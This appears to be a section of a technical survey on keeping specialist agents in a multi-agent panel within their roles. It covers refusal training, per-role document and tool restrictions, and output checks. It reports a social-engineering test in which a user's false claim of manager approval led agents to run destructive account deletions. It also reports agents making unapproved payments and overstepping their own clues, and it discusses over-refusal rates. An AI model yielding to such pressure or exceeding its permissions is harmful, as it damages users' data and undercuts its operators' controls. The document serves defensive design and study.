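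## Training, restricted access and output checks

Even with a careful prompt and a good router, a tax agent can write that the firm owes its designer no holiday pay. To avoid relying on the agent to follow its prompt, a developer can train the model to refuse questions outside its domain, withhold other agents' documents and tools, or check each reply before passing it on.

### Training a model to refuse

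*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of making a model accept some kinds of task and refuse all others, which the paper calls scoping. In one experiment, the model had to judge the sentiment of texts such as film reviews and refuse other requests, such as summarising an article. The researchers normally trained it on 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to refuse. They then tested it on kinds of request missing from the training examples, because no developer can list everything a user might ask.

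Every model had a system prompt that named the accepted tasks. The researchers tried four additions to it:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the correct answer to an accepted request and "I cannot answer that" to any other.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives the model both replies and trains it to prefer the right one.
- A probe is a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to accept the request.
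- Circuit Breakers, a method first designed to block dangerous requests, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes a request it should refuse.

Circuit Breakers minimises one quantity for each kind of request:

Accepted requests: ‖r_new(x) − r_old(x)‖²

Other requests: max(0, cos(r_new(x), r_old(x)))

Here r_old(x) and r_new(x) are the lists of numbers that represent request x inside the model before and after training. For accepted requests, training keeps the numbers close to their old values. For other requests, it pushes the cosine between the two lists towards zero, so that they no longer point in similar directions. The model's output then often breaks down, which would not help a firm that asked about holiday pay. One model trained this way answered a request for a letter to its younger self with "words words TV".

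The best method depended on how varied the refused requests in the training data were. With sentiment analysis as the accepted task, Circuit Breakers did relatively well when there were few kinds of refused request, and fine-tuning did better when there were more. The total number of examples stayed the same, so the improvement came from variety.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the model had to accept several kinds of task. In the table below, one model was trained to accept six language tasks, such as summarising and writing dialogue, and to refuse maths and programming. The other was trained to do the reverse. The "new" requests were general requests and question answering, which neither model was trained on.

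| Method | Language tasks accepted: wrong refusals | Language tasks accepted: new requests refused | Maths and programming accepted: wrong refusals | Maths and programming accepted: new requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
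| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

When fine-tuned on only two kinds of refusal, the model refused fewer new requests than it did with the prompt alone. Even with six kinds, it refused only about half of them. Training with Circuit Breakers made it refuse far more, but it kept the wrong refusals that the prompt had caused, because this method trains the model to leave its behaviour on accepted requests unchanged.

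In the experiments most relevant to a tax agent, Yunis and colleagues trained a model to accept one task within a category, such as summarising news, and refuse the rest of that category. All the trained methods learned this boundary when the refusal examples included the neighbouring tasks. Without those examples, the probe and the methods that used Circuit Breakers did best. So a developer who fine-tunes a tax agent should include plenty of employment-law questions among the refusals, rather than assume that the model will infer the boundary from questions about astronomy.

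The scoring is too coarse for questions that fall only partly within an expert's domain. Apart from the probe's decisions and broken text, a reply counted as a refusal if a word such as "cannot" or "sorry" appeared in its first 30 characters. "I can't advise on holiday, but she is self-employed for tax" would count as a refusal, while the same two points in reverse order would count as an answer. The training examples were all either full answers or full refusals, so a model that learned from them might refuse the firm's tax question too.

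### Teaching both sides of a boundary

Later work tries to make such boundaries more precise. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives the example of a civics tutor that must refuse to help with targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. Training on refusals raised one model's refusal rate from 9% to 85% on the forbidden requests, but also from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

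The remedy was to train on pairs of similar requests, one to refuse and one to answer. On pairs held out for testing, wrong refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. If a tax agent and an employment-law agent independently made wrong refusals at these rates, a firm that needed both would get a complete answer 92% of the time with the pairs and 45% without them. This is only a rough guide, because the boundary between tax and employment law may be harder to learn than the one in the study.

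Training pairs for a tax agent could contrast "Is our designer self-employed for tax?" with "Is our designer a worker?" The developer should also include questions that combine the two, each with an example reply that answers the tax part and refers the rest elsewhere. Otherwise the agent learns when to answer and when to refuse, but not how to do both in one reply.

Training can help when prompts alone don't get a model to refuse at the right times. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), small models told to refuse when their documents were insufficient often refused even when the documents contained the answer. Without the instruction, they no longer refused reliably, so the researchers turned to DPO.

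Fine-tuning isn't always the best use of a small set of examples. *Steering to Say No* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, using 200 training examples. In 41 of 48 settings, steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, led the models to refuse more out-of-scope questions than fine-tuning did.

Both methods need access to the model's internals or to a fine-tuning service. Training can require little data, since most methods in the study by Yunis and colleagues worked with as few as 128 examples. Writing good boundary examples takes more effort, and the developer has to revise them whenever a remit changes. Role Anchor, the training penalty described earlier, could help preserve a boundary during later training, but only once the model has learned it.

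### Giving each agent only its own documents

A developer can limit what each agent in a panel can search, just as organisations already restrict information according to who is asking for it. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) studies whether fine-tuned models can respect the access rights of different staff roles. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compares prompts and fine-tuning with a two-step design that separates the permission check from the answer.

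Yamamoto, Iida and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Knowledge Integration in Multi-Agent Systems for Content Inference*, gave each agent a database of research papers from one field. The agents tried to infer a paper's abstract from its title, and the researchers scored each attempt by its similarity to the real abstract. A single agent scored 0.535 with the databases for all fields and 0.552 with only the relevant ones. Teams of agents also scored slightly higher without the irrelevant databases in three of four arrangements.

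These gains are small compared with the variation between papers (standard deviations of about 0.07 to 0.14). The score also measures the quality of the answers, not whether an agent kept to its own field, and quality might improve simply because the agents have less irrelevant material to read.

Withholding documents doesn't remove what the model learned in training, because a search tool changes only the model's input. A tax agent whose search returns nothing on holiday pay can still answer from memory, and its answer may be worse than if it had read the employment guidance.

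Restricting an agent's documents makes drift easier to detect. If the developer requires a source for every claim, the tax agent will have trouble finding one for "No holiday is due". The checker still has to read the cited passage, because a tax manual may well discuss how to tax holiday pay, and the agent could wrongly cite that page as evidence about who is entitled to it.

### Tools that come with a role

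Restrictions on tools are firmer, because a program outside the model can block a forbidden action. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) describe such a program, Skilder, made by their employer. An agent starts with a list of the roles its session has permission to use. When it chooses one, it receives that role's instructions and tools, and Skilder's server runs only tools that belong to roles the agent has chosen.

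The researchers tested six models on customer-service tasks, comparing Skilder with a single agent that could see every tool and with a coordinator that delegated to specialists. In one scenario, a user received ordinary support, then claimed that a manager had approved deleting some accounts and pressed the agent to delete them. The single agent ran a destructive command in 23 of 60 trials. Such a command ran in three trials when the coordinator could reach all the specialists, and in none with Skilder, which had limited the session to the support role.

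Such a block still relies on the agent's judgement, as another scenario shows. A customer wanted a $1,200 refund, but the support role had a limit of $500, so the agent should have escalated the request without paying anything. Skilder prevented every payment above the limit, but in nine of 60 trials the agent paid $500 even though the customer hadn't agreed to accept the smaller amount.

Two scenarios crossed domains. In one, a conversation about a duplicate charge turned into a fraud investigation after the user pointed out suspicious signs. All three designs did about equally well, with 55 successes out of 60 when every tool was visible and 53 each for the coordinator and Skilder. In the other, the user began by asking in a single message for a cheaper plan and a repair to a broken feature, which required both the billing and support roles. This second scenario resembles the designer question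 because nobody tells the agent that it needs a second kind of expertise.

| Model | Every tool visible | Coordinator and specialists | Skilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 9/10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10/10 | 1/10 | 7/10 |
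| Total | 35/60 | 30/60 | 38/60 |

Skilder has the highest total, but only because of Gemma. Across the other five models, agents that could see every tool succeeded in 35 of 50 trials, Skilder in 28 and the coordinator in 20. As a coordinator, GPT-5.5 succeeded in all ten trials of the fraud scenario but in only one of ten in this scenario, where it often completed just one of the two tasks. Dividing tools among specialists can therefore leave half of a request that spans two domains undone, even if no specialist refuses.

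When a request spans two domains, Skilder lets one agent take on a second role. For the designer question, the same agent could load the tax role and then the employment-law role, so no second agent would contradict it. But the firm would also lose the chance for a second agent to notice something in the designer's contract that the first one missed.

The server controls only actions, so Skilder would let an agent write "You don't owe her holiday". The study also used invented customer data and a simulated server, which was programmed to reject forbidden calls and should be expected to do so. The results on ordinary support tasks are more informative. Skilder agents completed 198 of 240 tasks, compared with 229 when every tool was visible, mostly because Qwen and Ministral struggled to choose a role and load its tools.

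The restriction can save money for a company with a large catalogue of tools. With 225 tools, one customer lookup used about 9,100 tokens through Skilder and 51,300 with every tool visible. The two designs cost about the same at 30 tools, and a panel whose agents have one search tool each would need far fewer than that.

### Agents that hold separate clues

Strict limits on what each agent knows can also make a team harder to coordinate. *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, 2026), a workshop paper, tests this with a logic puzzle about the residents, colours, pets and drinks of four houses. One agent had clues about which things go together, such as Alice and the red house. Another had clues about position, and a third had clues that ruled options out. A language-model planner chose which agent to ask next and what to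 ask about. A shared memory listed the options still open.

The researchers tried three kinds of agent: language models given clues in ordinary English, language models given clues written like computer code, and solvers written in Prolog, a logic programming language. The solvers could draw only conclusions that followed from their own clues.

| Agents | Puzzle solved | Rounds that made progress | Role compliance | Unsupported eliminations |
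|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, ordinary English | Yes | 13 | 88.9% | 4 |
| Language models, code-like clues | Yes | 14 | 81.0% | 12 |
| Prolog solvers | No | 5 | 100% | 0 |

The team stalled only when its agents were Prolog solvers. The planner then kept asking similar questions that produced nothing new. The language-model agents finished the puzzle, but they sometimes ruled out options their own clues didn't exclude. Osama and colleagues suggest the team's success may have depended partly on this overstepping.

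That remains uncertain because the researchers used one small puzzle and mainly examined single runs. Their compliance rule also counts removing an option that is already gone as a violation, although this is harmless. The stall was avoidable, since the team with Prolog solvers reached the correct solution once the researchers added checks on the planner's steps and a review of its plan.

Work on the bookkeeper's final payment could stall in the same way if the coordinator kept asking the tax agent without telling it her notice period. If agents are not allowed to guess at each other's answers, the coordinator has to be better at passing facts between them.

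### Agent Trajectory Control, step by step

An output check can catch sentences that need no tool. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, describe a system called Agent Trajectory Control that examines each message after an agent writes it and before the other agents read it. It works as follows:

1. Role contract. For each agent, the developer writes a description, examples of suitable messages, a list of permitted speech acts (such as asserting, verifying or delegating), and lists of required and prohibited behaviours.
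2. Encoding. A small model converts the message and its context into a list of numbers, z. The descriptions and examples define a region for each role in the same space of numbers.
3. Scoring. The system calculates four kinds of drift, described below.
4. Weighted sum. It combines them into a single score, which the researchers call role-drift energy.
5. Correction. It finds a target close to z that lies inside the agent's own region and has little overlap with the regions of other agents.
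6. Regeneration. A language model rewrites the message to fit the target and the contract.
7. Recheck. The system scores the rewritten message in the same way.

The four drift terms are:

D_out = ‖z − Pz‖²

D_leak = ‖Qz‖²

D_ling = total confidence that the message contains speech acts the role may not perform

D_logic = prohibited behaviours present + required behaviours missing

Pz is the part of z that lies in the agent's own region, and Qz is the part that lies in the combined region of all the other agents. The weighted sum is:

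E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 × D_ling + 0.75 × D_logic

In a pilot study, messages that kept to their role averaged 0.18, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.05 on the four terms, which gives an energy of about 0.36. Messages that drifted from their role averaged 0.57, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.31, which gives about 1.47.

The correction step picks the point z′ in the agent's own region that minimises ‖z′ − z‖² + 0.5 × ‖Qz′‖². In one example, an agent whose job was to store information recommended option B because it was cheaper. The rewritten message said only that the agent would record option B as having the lowest cost.

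In the published algorithm, the system rechecks the rewritten message's score but releases the message whatever the result. The mathematical guarantee covers the target numbers but not the text that the model writes from them. A developer could add a rule to hold back rewritten messages that still score badly.

### The test with twelve agents

Maliha and colleagues tested ATC on EntCollabBench, a set of office workflows in which agents have different permissions and some steps need approval. Their hardest version used twelve agents built on at least five model families.

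| Method | Task score | Role consistency | Role-drift energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 55.1 | 65.8% | 0.43 |
| Role prompts alone | 59.2 | 67.4% | 0.41 |
| Explicit role field in every message | 62.9 | 72.6% | 0.35 |
| Fixed order of communication | 66.8 | 78.2% | 0.29 |
| ATC | 76.4 | 93.5% | 0.11 |

The task score is the best evidence for ATC because it measures whether the team completed the workflow. ATC calculates role-drift energy and is designed to lower it, so a low value mainly shows that the controller works as designed. An automated judge scores role consistency using a fixed rubric, and Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased.

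ATC also helped when the researchers deliberately asked an agent to do another agent's job, much like asking a tax agent about holiday pay. Teams completed 70.8% of these tasks with ATC, 49.3% with an explicit role field and 42.5% with prompts alone.

Two of the other results are hard to explain. Without the rewriting step, the task score was still 69.7, more than ten points above prompts alone, although a check that only measures drift shouldn't improve the team's work. The reported number of model calls also looks low. ATC rewrites every message, which should roughly double the calls unless the team needs fewer messages, but the average rose only from 12.4 to 15.2 per task. The average time rose from 24.3 to 32.4 seconds. Other developers should measure the added calls and time for themselves.

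A version that uses less computation rewrites a message only if the message's energy exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, the system rewrote about a quarter of the messages, scored 71.3 on the tasks and had a role consistency of 85.1%.

### Why neighbouring subjects are harder to check

ATC mainly enforces functional roles, such as planning, retrieving and verifying. The twelve-agent team included one "domain specialist" rather than several in neighbouring subjects. A tax agent and an employment-law agent both assert, explain and ask questions, so a list of permitted speech acts can't distinguish between them.

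The two terms based on regions depend on how far apart the subjects are. Suppose each role's region is a single direction and every message has length 1. If the tax and employment-law directions have a cosine of 0.8, the tax agent's messages score as follows:

Message purely about tax: D_out = 0, D_leak = 0.8² = 0.64, total 0.64

Message purely about employment law: D_out = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, D_leak = 1, total 1.36

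With a cosine of 0.2, the totals would be 0.04 and 1.96. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how similar vocabulary narrows the gap between a proper answer and drift. With the closer subjects, a threshold of 0.50 would trigger a rewrite of even a perfect tax answer.

The list of prohibited behaviours is more promising. For example, the tax agent's contract could forbid it to state whether someone is entitled to holiday. But a program would then have to recognise such statements reliably, which is much the same task as tagging claims by domain.

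Rewriting can also damage a good message. Maliha and colleagues examined 100 messages in which the agents' responsibilities properly overlapped and found harmful corrections in 5.6% of cases. When they quadrupled the penalty for overlap, the figure rose to 18.4%. In the designer's case, a rewrite might remove the tax agent's remark that she can send a substitute, because it sounds like employment law. The coordinator would then lose a fact that both agents need.

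### Comparing the three remedies

| | Training | Restricted access | Output checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Boundary examples, and new training when a remit changes | Separate collections and permissions, and extra steps for the agent | A contract for each agent, and extra work on every message |
| Likely failure on the designer question | The agent refuses the tax part too | The agent answers on holiday from memory, or nobody handles one part | The check misses the holiday claim, or a rewrite removes a useful fact |
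| Strongest evidence | Tests of refusals on several models | Blocked actions in a vendor's simulation | Higher team scores on three benchmarks in one study |

Training has the most direct evidence of changing which questions a model will answer, though the results come mostly from single models and clearly different tasks. Restricting access is the most dependable way to stop an agent from taking forbidden actions, but it does little to stop the agent from giving opinions it shouldn't. ATC has the largest reported effect on a team's work, but it still needs confirmation from other researchers and from panels of subject experts. All three take more effort to set up than the short prompt reminders that Lei and colleagues tested.

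The methods also differ in how much work they require when the panel changes. Suppose the developer adds a pensions agent. With restricted access, the new agent needs its own documents and permissions, and the tax agent can stay as it is. With ATC, the developer writes a contract for the new agent, and the system recalculates the regions that the other agents should avoid. With training, a tax agent that had learned to answer pension questions would need new examples and another round of training before it began to refer them to the pensions agent.
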